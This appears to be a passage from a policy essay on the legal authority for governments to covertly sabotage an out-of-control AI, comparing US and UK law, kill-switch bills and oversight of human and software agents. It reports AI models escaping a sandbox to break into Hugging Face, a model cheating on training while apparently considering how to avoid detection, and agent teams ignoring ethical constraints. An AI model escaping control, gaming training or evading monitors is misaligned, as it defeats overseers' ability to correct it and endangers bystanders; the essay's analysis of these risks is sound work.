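| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A Secretary of State |
| When | After an AI system has resisted shutdown, hidden something from its monitors, escaped control, or unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | When there are reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise important computer networks and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
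| What it can stop | A company's AI system, or some users' access to it | An AI system or a whole data centre |
| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate if possible |
| Courts | The company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review | If the government closes premises or turns off systems by force, the operator can ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation |
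| Punishment | Up to $20 million for each day a company disobeys an order | A criminal offence for data centres that don't make the required preparations |

Neither draft requires a judge's approval before the shutdown. But the company would know who had given the order and could challenge it, which the victim of a secret attack can't do. The American bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so the evidence would still exist if the government was wrong. But the agency's code would corrupt the system that could show whether the attack had been justified.

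Under the American bill, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence would only advise, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could overrule both. A company could ask the Homeland Security Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario broadly, covering any system that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a chatbot that flatters its users against its maker's wishes. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, so flattery would presumably not lead to a shutdown, but the definition would still leave a lot to the secretary's judgement.

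The bill is also too narrow, because it might not cover unreleased AI systems, which may include the most dangerous one. It applies only to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The unreleased OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face might therefore fall outside it. The bill also exempts incidents in structured testing, and a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's test still counted as a test after the models left the sandbox. The British amendment has a similar gap, because it covers only AI that is available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services.

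Neither is law. The American bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first. The British government rejected the idea in September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". According to the BBC account relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a fair objection to using the power against a model that anyone can download, but it is weaker if the dangerous system is running in one British data centre.

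The government has sought related powers. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes government clauses that would let a minister direct providers of essential services to disable a supplier's products if these threatened national security. The minister could also keep the direction secret by forbidding the recipient to reveal that it existed. In October the government proposed a further clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving the government wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of AI among ten gaps in British law.

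American courts can already authorise the government to delete dangerous software from bystanders' computers. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of privately owned email servers and delete tools that hackers had left there. The FBI did not ask the owners but tried to notify them afterwards, and the Justice Department announced the operation within days. If an AI system copied itself onto rented servers in the United States, the FBI could seek a similar warrant. Deleting the system would be much harder, though, because unlike the tools deleted in 2021, it could act to avoid deletion.

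### A minister alone, or a minister and a judge

British law treats secret action abroad very differently depending on whether the aim is to learn something or to break something.

Section 7 of the UK's *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, which journalists call the James Bond clause, lets a Secretary of State authorise almost any kind of act abroad. A person who carries out an authorised act is not liable for it under British criminal or civil law. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the intelligence services, said in its 2017 report that an authorisation can cover either one specific act or a range of activities.

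The minister must be satisfied that the operation is necessary for the service's work and that adequate arrangements exist to ensure the "nature and likely consequences" of the acts will be reasonable. An authorisation lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. In an urgent case a senior official can sign instead if the minister has expressly agreed, but an authorisation signed this way expires after five working days. No judge is involved before the operation.

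The reasonableness test at least requires someone to consider the consequences, which section 3093 does not. But the test is looser than the British rule for interfering with property at home. Under section 5 of the same act, the minister must find the action proportionate and consider whether other means could achieve the same result. Section 7 does not require the minister to consider other means, so a minister could lawfully approve the sabotage of a foreign data centre without asking whether anyone had tried contacting the company.

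Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence service generally needs a warrant to hack a computer for information if any of the work takes place in Britain, even if the computer is abroad. Under a safeguard known as the double lock, a minister's decision to issue the warrant takes effect only when a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, has approved it. The commissioner reviews whether the minister could properly conclude that the hacking was necessary and proportionate, rather than deciding the case afresh. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can take the matter to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system. In an urgent case the hacking can begin on the minister's decision alone, but a commissioner must review that decision within three working days, and the hacking must stop if the commissioner refuses approval.

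These warrants are for obtaining communications and other information, so code that only destroys doesn't need one. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, working from its headquarters in Cheltenham, needs a judge's approval to read a foreign AI laboratory's messages but only a minister's signature to wreck the laboratory's model. The rule makes sense as a protection for privacy, the main controversy when Parliament passed the 2016 act, but less sense for an agency whose worst mistakes would be acts of destruction. Sabotage usually requires spying first, so a judge would probably see part of the plan, but would be reviewing only the spying and could not veto the attack.

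Section 7 covers only the functions of MI6 and GCHQ, so a new British agency couldn't rely on it unless Parliament amended it or the government set the agency up inside one of those services. MI6's legal functions might be hard to apply, because they concern the "actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands", and an AI system that nobody controls is not a person in law. Government lawyers could probably overcome this by pointing to the company that built the system or the people whose servers it occupies. GCHQ's functions are easier to apply, since they include interfering with equipment in the interests of national security.

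### Companies that hack for the government

In August 2026 Donald Trump signed a White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), that brings private companies into offensive hacking. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security will vet American companies and contract with them. These companies can then break into foreign criminals' systems to spy on them, or disrupt and destroy those systems.

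This is much more restrictive than a general licence to hack. Each department appoints a director, and the two must coordinate before either approves an operation. The company needs written approval before each operation. The directors cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or anything that would amount to a use of force under international law. If a company finds it has mistakenly hit an American or a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this. The departments can require the company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

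Cooper and Chertoff compare the scheme to ordinary defence contracting and identify several gaps. The memorandum leaves open whether someone more senior could approve the lethal operations that the directors can't. It does not cover breaches of foreign law or lawsuits by third parties whose systems the company damages. No court has squarely decided whether the hacking law's exemption for government agencies also protects a company working for one. Whether a judge must approve an operation probably depends on its details and location.

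The scheme would be hard to use against a runaway AI. Its only permitted targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime and are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly directed by one. Software that nobody controls is not obviously a group. The scheme fits better if criminals have stolen a model and are using it for fraud.

Even then, one of its rules makes attacks on the wrong target more likely. Officials must assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This makes it easier to pursue gangs that governments secretly use. But in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the right response depended heavily on whether a state was behind the attack. A company that relied on the assumption could attack a foreign government's AI project while believing it was targeting thieves.

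The memorandum also doesn't mention findings. Section 3093 exempts traditional law enforcement by American law enforcement agencies from the need for one, and the scheme presumably relies on this, since the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security control every operation. It is debatable whether destroying servers abroad through contractors counts as traditional law enforcement. If it doesn't, and the government means to hide its role, the operation may need a finding by the president.

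### Why permission at home is not enough

Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice over a covert campaign that President Reagan had approved. The CIA had laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours and supported rebels fighting the government. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by using force against Nicaragua, intervening in its affairs and violating its sovereignty. Reagan's approval was no defence, and it even helped to show that the United States was responsible, because it tied the mining to the head of the government.

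States owe their international duties to one another, so one state can't release itself from them by changing its own law. The United Nations' International Law Commission put this rule into its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A finding or a section 7 authorisation determines whether an officer has broken American or British law. The host country can still prosecute the officer under its own law and hold the officer's government responsible.

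How seriously an operation breached international law would depend on its effects. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. A cyberattack that killed patients could plausibly count as force. One that only corrupted an AI model probably would not, and governments disagree about whether it would be unlawful at all. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, argued that international law had no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty through cyberspace, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in its affairs. France took a stricter view in 2019, holding that a cyberattack on French systems could itself violate French sovereignty.

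The surest way to make an operation lawful is to get the host country's consent, which a treaty could provide in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft of such a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, far fewer than today's leading models need, and would monitor large groups of AI chips. Members' intelligence services would pass information to a shared technical body, which could have inspectors visit suspicious sites.

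If there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence anyway, a member could take what the draft calls protective action, such as a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or the destruction of hardware. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions. The member would also have to limit harm to civilians where practicable, and explain publicly what it had attacked and why as soon as security allowed. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

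This would solve some of the problems that make secret sabotage so dangerous. The victim would know who had attacked and what would make the attacks stop. Inspectors might find out that a suspicious transfer was a backup before anyone attacked. But the draft would protect an operation only if the state behind it eventually admitted to it, which leaves little room for an agency that never admits anything. Its authors accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

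The draft also has a legal weakness, because it allows protective action against countries that haven't joined, and a treaty cannot bind them. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, including before an attack has happened. That is a controversial reading of the UN Charter, which takes priority over other treaties. China and the United States could agree to let each other's agencies sabotage their laboratories, but their consent would not make it lawful to bomb a laboratory in a third country.

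### The example operation

If the agency is American and civilian, the director has to reach the president within the 36 hours. The president can approve the operation straight away, and the written finding might not be due until after the operation ends. The officer can't begin before the president approves. If the code goes in at hour 30 and the president agrees at hour 31, the finding can cover only what happens after hour 31.

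A general finding signed months earlier might make the call unnecessary, but it might be too vague to show that the president considered this kind of target, let alone one connected to hospitals. If the president can't be reached and no such finding exists, the government may be tempted to hand the code to Cyber Command, because the defence secretary could then approve the attack. Military lawyers would ask how much harm to expect at the hospitals, which the agency's engineers don't know.

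The August memorandum wouldn't allow a private contractor to carry out the operation, because the data centre's owner is not a criminal group. The directors would also have no power to approve it if losing the records was likely to kill patients.

The AI Kill Switch Act might offer a better option if it became law. An AI system that gained access to its own weights without permission would meet the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario. If the company was American and large enough, Homeland Security could order it to shut the model down, and the company would have to keep a copy for investigators. The order would do little against a foreign company with no American business, or against copies already on other people's servers.

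A British agency inside GCHQ would need the double lock for much of the hacking that revealed the transfers, if its staff did the work from Britain. For the sabotage, it would need only the minister's approval. If the minister agreed but couldn't sign in time, a senior official could sign instead. The minister would have to be satisfied with the arrangements for keeping the consequences reasonable, and would probably ask about the hospitals. The agency would answer with its own engineers' estimate, which no one outside the government would have to check before the agency inserted the code.

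Some of the rented servers might turn out to be in Britain. If the agency had believed a server was abroad, Section 7 would let it continue for up to five working days after learning otherwise, as long as a minister could have authorised the same act in Britain. That is far longer than the 36 hours, so the agency could finish the attack on a British company's server without a new warrant. Section 3093 has no such grace period, so if an American agency found a copy in Virginia, it would be safest to leave it to the FBI and a judge.

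Neither country's approval would bind the government that hosts the data centre. That government's consent would settle most of the international problem, but if it is behind the transfers, asking would warn it. If it isn't, it may be the only government that could lawfully send its own engineers into the building and protect the hospitals' records before anyone switched the system off.

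## Who checks the agents in the field, human and software

A president or minister approves an operation on the facts available that day. Some of those facts may have changed by the time an officer is inside the data centre, and the officer may be the only person who can see the change. From then on, the agency depends on written limits, a supervisor's approval for each new step, a lawyer on call, conditions for stopping, records made at the time, and the officer's willingness to refuse an unlawful order. Secrecy, distance and haste can weaken all of these safeguards.

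### Checks on an officer

From 1995, CIA surveillance planes guided Peruvian air force fighters to suspected drug flights under procedures that were strict on paper. Before firing, the Peruvians had to identify the aircraft, warn it to land and get a commander's permission. On 20 April 2001 they shot down a plane carrying American missionaries, killing a woman and her baby. The CIA crew had doubted that it was a smuggler's plane but failed to stop the attack. In 2008 the CIA's inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside with some legal independence, found that people in the programme had routinely skipped the required steps. Fighters had often fired within minutes of sighting a plane. A real smuggler might have escaped while they followed the procedure. An officer trying to stop an AI system that was copying itself would face similar pressure to skip steps.

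Britain has unusually detailed rules for running undercover sources, which is a comparable job. A source is someone who uses a relationship to gather information secretly, such as an informant in a gang or an undercover police officer. The UK government's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* divides responsibility among three people. A handler deals with the source from day to day, a controller supervises the handler, and an authorising officer approves what the source may do. Authorising officers can't approve their own activities and should be independent of the investigation where possible. Independence may not be possible in a very secret operation, because the few people who know about it planned it.

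A source who is going to commit a crime needs an authorisation with clear limits. These are harder to set in a hurry, because the easiest way to prepare for surprises is to word the permission broadly. If something unforeseen happens, the source's handlers record it as soon as they can and then assess whether the authorisation covered it. Reviewing events afterwards is hard to avoid when the source works at a distance, but the supervisor is then judging a step the source has already taken, usually from the source's own account.

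Under the code of practice, an authorising officer who is unsure whether an act would be a crime should consider asking a lawyer, but may go ahead if advice isn't reasonably available. Secrecy limits who can advise, because the lawyer needs a security clearance and will probably work for the agency. In Northern Ireland in the 1980s, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had a legal adviser who regularly advised on particular operations. The Army unit and the police branch that ran informants there seem to have had no such adviser.

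The authorising officer must cancel an authorisation when the crime is no longer necessary or proportionate, and the source should be told. This works only if the message arrives in time, and Washington's order to stop the sabotage of Cuba in 1962 did not. American nuclear bombers in the Cold War followed a safer rule, turning back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. Under that rule a broken radio ends the mission, which is better than attacking if the target might be the wrong one. But an enemy who can jam the radio can also stop a justified attack.

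In an urgent case the authorising officer can approve a crime orally, and the permission lasts 72 hours. Someone must write down the approval as a priority, but the full details can usually wait until the next working day. An officer abroad can't safely carry notes, so the record will mostly be what headquarters heard and chose to write down, and it may be incomplete. According to the Senate's study of the CIA's detention programme, officers at a secret prison questioned the legality of a prisoner's interrogation in 2002, and the head of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center told them to keep such doubts out of written messages.

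The remaining check is an agent's own refusal to carry out an order. American soldiers must disobey an order that is plainly unlawful, and a military court convicted Lieutenant William Calley in 1971 for the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam although he said he had been following orders. Some of his men had refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown out. These men could see the people they were protecting, but an officer who plugs a memory stick into a server can't see the patients whose records are on it. The officer may also know only one part of the plan, and has no colleague nearby to ask. The order may even be lawful in the officer's own country, in which case a duty to refuse unlawful orders would do little to protect the hospitals.

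### MI5's secret policy

Informants in a violent group can rarely avoid committing crimes, because membership itself may be a crime. For decades, British governments relied on such informants without settling in law what the informants were allowed to do.

Brian Nelson was a British Army agent and a senior member of the Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland. In the early 1990s he pleaded guilty to offences that included conspiracy to murder. Members of the group had murdered the Belfast lawyer Pat Finucane in 1989, and an official review by Desmond de Silva in 2012 found "significant doubt" that the murder would have happened without the involvement of parts of the state. *Authorising Crime* (Scott, 2021) recounts that after Nelson's conviction, sources and handlers asked what their legal position was and got no satisfactory answer. Draft guidelines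 from 1989, which the Solicitor General of the day summed up as "Don't get caught", told informants that they had no immunity but allowed the police to use people they believed to be criminals.

MI5 had its own guidelines from the early 1990s. The Court of Appeal's *Privacy International & Ors v Secretary of State & Ors* (2021) reproduces the 2011 version with parts blacked out. An MI5 officer could authorise an agent's part in a crime if there was a real prospect of learning about serious crime, MI5 could not readily get the information another way, and the benefit outweighed the harm. The authorisation had "no legal effect" and gave nobody immunity. It served as a record in case police or prosecutors asked questions, and MI5 could use it to argue that a prosecution would not be in the public interest.

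In 2012 David Cameron, then prime minister, asked Sir Mark Waller, a former appeal judge, to review how MI5 applied the guidelines, but expressly excluded any endorsement of their legality. In 2014 Cameron turned the request into a formal direction, which he also kept secret. Four campaign groups challenged the policy in what became known as the Third Direction case, because only two other such directions were publicly known. According to Privacy International's *Third Direction challenge*, the case began in June 2017 and the government published the direction in March 2018 because it faced having to defend the case.

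In 2019 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, ruled by three votes to two that MI5's policy of authorising informants to commit crimes was lawful. The Security Service Act 1989 lists MI5's functions but doesn't mention a power to authorise crimes. The majority reasoned that MI5 must have been running criminal informants before 1989 and that Parliament could not have meant to stop it. Charles Flint, dissenting, accepted that MI5 had applied the policy with scrupulous care but found no legal basis for it in the Act. Graham Zellick, the other dissenter, thought Parliament would be "astonished" to learn it had granted such a power.

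The Court of Appeal unanimously agreed with the majority in March 2021. It held that MI5's officers had the power, as part of their job, to direct informants who committed crimes, but that prosecutors could still charge both the officers and the informants. The judges therefore concluded that the policy put nobody above the law. Flint had found it "extraordinary" that the state could authorise an act and then prosecute the person who carried it out.

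Scott thinks prosecutors would very likely have followed MI5's view, which would amount to immunity in practice. Figures on how often MI5 asked prosecutors to hold back, and how often prosecutors agreed, could show whether this is right, but the figures are secret. Scott also points out that nobody could have worked out from the 1989 Act that such a policy existed.

The ruling would give a government less help than it might hope in arguing that a short law giving a new agency the task of stopping dangerous AI also implied a power to commit whatever crimes the task required. The judges relied on operational necessity, but also on MI5's long practice before 1989, and a new agency would have no earlier practice to continue.

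### The 2021 Act

The UK Parliament's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* became law eight days before the appeal judgment. It lets designated officers in the intelligence services, the armed forces, the police and several other bodies, including the Gambling Commission, authorise sources to commit crimes.

The authorising officer must believe the authorisation is necessary for national security, to prevent or detect crime or disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. They must also believe the crime is proportionate to its purpose, and consider whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve the same thing. Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act has no such requirement, so a spy inside a British AI company would work under a stricter test than an officer sent to wreck a foreign one.

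Unlike MI5's old policy, the Act gives immunity. Authorised conduct is "lawful for all purposes", which rules out prosecution and civil claims, and this can protect the handler as well as the source. It doesn't protect a source who commits a crime that goes beyond the authorisation. But under the UK government's code of practice, the body that runs the source decides whether to report that crime to anyone who could investigate it. The body must still record the crime and be able to explain its response to inspectors.

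An authorisation doesn't need a judge's approval, so the source can start at once. The authorising officer must notify a Judicial Commissioner within seven days, stating the grounds and the crime. If the commissioner objects, the officer consults someone more senior and then decides what to do. The House of Lords voted for a version in which the commissioner could rule that an authorisation should not have been granted, but the Commons rejected it. Scott describes what remains as data-gathering that may help to assess the system as a whole but is unlikely to prevent abuse in a particular case.

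Lord Anderson, a former independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, defended leaving judges out. He argued that a judge can weigh a request to tap a phone from a careful written application, but that using an informant depends on close knowledge of an unreliable person in a fast-changing situation. This is persuasive for informants but much less so for planned sabotage, where the agency would have a written plan and its engineers' estimate of the damage, and a judge could read both before the officer left. Anderson's argument applies again once the officer is inside the building.

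IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* found that most authorisations under the Act were good, though some described the crime only in general terms and a small number of notices arrived late. The crimes it describes are mostly police matters, such as buying guns, drugs or stolen goods. One common authorisation lets informants on state benefits keep quiet about their rewards, because declaring the money could expose them. Good results with small, repeated crimes like these are weak evidence of how well the rules would work for a single act of sabotage that nobody had tried before.

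### Should the law list forbidden crimes?

The Act doesn't rule out authorising any crime, however serious. Ministers can ban the authorisation of particular conduct by order. During the bill's passage the Lords added a list of crimes that nobody could authorise, including torture, sexual offences and intentionally or recklessly causing death or serious injury. The Commons removed the list.

The government argued that a published list would give gangs, terrorists and hostile states a checklist for exposing sources. It said that if the law barred sources from committing murder, a gang could order a suspected informant to kill someone and treat refusal as proof. The government added that the necessity and proportionality requirements and the Human Rights Act already prevented abuse. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was not convinced, and noted that Canada's equivalent law contains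 specific limits. The government replied that Northern Ireland posed particular difficulties for Britain.

The checklist argument depends on a group testing its own members' loyalty. It might apply to a source inside a criminal gang that had stolen an AI model, but nobody is likely to test a data centre engineer by asking the engineer to delete hospital records. A law for the agency could therefore forbid attacks on medical systems, or any attack whose effect on them is unknown, without endangering its officers. The drawback would be that an AI's operators, or the AI itself, could protect copies of the AI by putting them next to hospital systems.

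### The Army's hacking agents

A government could also send software, such as an AI agent, instead of an officer. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task with little or no supervision, often using a large language model. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage programme at US Army Cyber Command. One document, which the command circulated to potential contractors, describes agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets".

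Taken literally, that wording lets the software both find the target and attack it, although a person might still have to choose the target or approve the attack. The wording describes what the Army wants to buy, which may differ a lot from what it eventually uses. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called the idea "incredibly dangerous" and pointed out that AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems they were not meant to target. OpenAI's models did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

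That episode also shows that step-by-step approval would be of little use. Even 10,000 actions in a weekend, fewer than OpenAI's agent carried out, is about one every 17 seconds, day and night. A supervisor could approve the start of such an attack and a few important steps, such as entering a new network or deleting anything, but would have to leave the rest to the software.

### Officials who might refuse

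*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that governments stay within the law partly because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse plainly unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. Its example is South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders after the president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. If AI takes over the jobs of soldiers and officials, there may be nobody left to refuse or delay unlawful orders.

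Forethought's earlier report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), explains how this could happen without anyone planning a coup. A government in a tense stand-off rushes to deploy robots in place of soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first, so the robots may follow an illegal order. The scenario is invented and assumes AI much more capable than what existed when Forethought wrote it. But a secret agency could make the same mistake with one hacking program, and far fewer people could notice.

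The South Korean example doesn't transfer easily to a secret agency. The troops were in the middle of the capital, in front of television cameras, and within hours parliament had voted to end martial law. Commanders who hesitated had good reason to think the law and the public were on their side. An officer abroad under a false name has none of this support. Human refusal is therefore probably a weaker check in secret operations than Forethought's argument implies, and replacing the officer with software would remove less of a check than replacing an army would.

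Many of the remedies are meant to keep refusal possible. Developers could train government AI to follow the law even when instructed otherwise, though somebody would still have to decide which laws and how the system should handle doubtful cases. Forethought also suggests requiring several people to authorise the most dangerous uses and keeping full logs as official records, which software could scan for misconduct. The 2025 report recommends buying military AI from more than one supplier and preventing any single person from directing enough of it to seize power.

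A software agent that followed only the law of the agency's own country would still be free to carry out most sabotage abroad, so its instructions would also have to cover harm to bystanders.

### The school in Minab

A human can approve an attack and still fail to check it. During the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven, an AI system that helps the military find and choose targets, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed out-of-date intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

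Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

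These accounts may all be partly true. If the intelligence was old, the software could have worked as designed and still passed on a bad target, much as the CIA did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Having a person make the final decision helps only if they have the time and information to disagree. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so they may have spent far longer on each one, but the public evidence doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

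### Teams of agents

An agency that used software would probably divide the work among several AI agents, as companies do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, each for a simulated consultancy or software company. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following their ethical instructions. Agents that each handled a small part of the problem lost track of the overall restrictions, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

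A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), traced much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents respected the boundaries of each other's work, so none of them addressed safety problems that weren't part of anyone's job. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have a coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for all the agents.

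These were simulated office jobs, so the size of the effect in a hacking operation is unknown. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, drawing on a talk by OpenAI, describes something similar in a real cyberattack, where an agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. In the example operation, one agent might map the network while another prepared the destructive code and a third watched the transfers. None would be responsible for the hospitals unless someone gave one of them that job.

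Human intelligence services have the same weakness. De Silva's review of the Finucane murder said that accountability was essential when one organisation passes intelligence to another, which then decides how to use it.

### Officers and software compared

An officer can refuse for a reason that nobody foresaw. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an apparent American missile launch as a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and a real first strike would have used far more. A well-trained AI agent could reason the same way, and so might every copy of it, but copies of a badly trained agent might all make the same mistake, whereas a second officer might disagree with the first. An agency can also choose how willing its software is to refuse. The agency would need a model without the usual filters against hacking, as in OpenAI's test, and whoever removed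 those filters could also remove other restrictions.

Software should keep better records than human officers, since it can log every command and often writes out its reasoning. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, notes that an institution can also pause an AI agent, copy it and examine its internal workings, none of which it can do with an officer's mind. But the written reasoning may mislead. Graves describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. Graves proposes that intelligence agencies vet their AI agents repeatedly, as they do their staff. An agent cut off inside a foreign network also can't send its logs home, and leaving them behind gives the agency away.

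Software can act faster than a human officer, which is an advantage if the threat is real. If the alarm is false, the delay is useful, because while the officer spends hours travelling and getting past security, somebody at headquarters might learn that the transfers that raised the alarm are a backup.

The threat of punishment can deter an officer, who knows beforehand that the government can dismiss or prosecute them. Deleting an AI agent may prevent it from repeating a mistake, but there is no reason to assume that the prospect of deletion deters it. Responsibility therefore has to fall on whoever built, approved or deployed the agent, and it is harder to assign when several agents share the work. Srinivasan (2026), writing for a law journal's blog, argues that the liability rules now being drafted assume a single agent, while real systems often pass tasks between agents from different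 companies. The agency could avoid part of this problem by naming, before each operation, one person who answers for everything the software does.

### The example operation

At hour 30 the officer is in the server room with the code on a memory stick. A maintenance schedule on the wall lists a full backup for that night. This is better evidence than anything the agency had when it asked for approval, but it doesn't settle the question, since a thief might choose the night of a backup to hide the theft.

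The officer can stop the operation by leaving, and may be the only person who knows there is a reason to. Officers who have spent months getting into a building may not want to leave because of a piece of paper. A rule made beforehand would help, such as one requiring officers who find any sign of a scheduled backup to wait and report it.

If the officer gets a message out, a supervisor, the agency's director, the president or the minister can call off the operation. All of them work for the government that ordered the attack, and they know only what the officer has told them. The agency's lawyer can advise stopping but can't insist on it unless the agency's rules allow it. A British judge reviewing an urgent hacking warrant could end the spying but not the sabotage. Even if the 2021 Act applied, the judge's notice could arrive days after the operation was over. Nobody has asked the company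 or the hospitals about the backup, though they know more about it than anyone in the agency.

An AI agent already inside the network might find the backup schedule sooner by searching the company's files. It would stop only if it had been instructed to treat the schedule as a reason to stop. In a team of agents, the one that found the schedule might not be the one about to release the code. A designated safety lead could help if it had the power to delay the others.

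Whether it used an officer or software, the agency could write the code to do nothing until headquarters sent a final confirmation. If the connection failed, the hospitals' records would survive, but an AI that really was escaping would have the remaining six hours to finish.

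## Whether the size of the threat can excuse breaking the law

Suppose the agency's lawyers conclude that an operation would be illegal, but the director believes the AI could kill everyone if nobody stops it. The director might argue that no legal limit is worth that risk. This is the best argument for letting the agency act as it sees fit, and it's hard to answer without looking at the numbers.

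### The expected-value argument

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is out of control and will cause a catastrophe if the agency does nothing. Let *d* be the chance that an attack would then prevent the catastrophe, *L* the number of people it would kill, and *C* the number of deaths the attack itself would cause on average. The attack saves more lives than it costs if

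*pdL* > *C*.

About 8 billion people are alive, so if the attack would kill 100 hospital patients, it passes this test whenever *pd*, the chance of preventing a catastrophe, is above one in 80 million. An agency might put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the chance that its code would help at one in 100. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, which would save 8,000 lives on average, so the agency would sacrifice the 100 patients. Some philosophers also count the people who would never be born, which makes *L* far larger and lets even smaller chances justify an attack.

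The result depends almost entirely on *L*. If the chance were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the attack would save only eight lives on average and fail the test. But nobody can tell those two chances apart for an event that has never happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is large enough to outweigh his doubts.

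The inequality also leaves out the chance that the attack causes a catastrophe of its own, for example by starting a nuclear war. If that chance is *x*, and the catastrophe would be just as large, the condition becomes

(*pd* − *x*)*L* > *C*.

Suppose the attack has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one in 5,000 chance of causing one. On average, it would cause 800,000 more deaths than it prevented, not counting the patients. A large *L* then favours whichever choice is less likely to end in catastrophe, and the agency may not know which that is. An agency set up to find dangerous AI will probably have spent more time estimating *p* than *x*.

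The agency should also count only the benefit an attack offers beyond the lawful alternatives. If a phone call to the company has a 60% chance of stopping the AI and sabotage has a 70% chance, *d* is closer to 10% than to 70%.

None of this defeats the argument when the evidence is good. If the agency had solid grounds for thinking that an AI was about to kill millions, and a safe way to stop it, few people would want the agency to obey a statute and let them die. Even defenders of absolute rights tend to make an exception here. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) cites Charles Fried, who argues that rights can be absolute within their scope but concedes that it would be "fanatical" to insist on this when killing one innocent person might save a whole nation. So the harder problem is who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and what happens to them if they are wrong.

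### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

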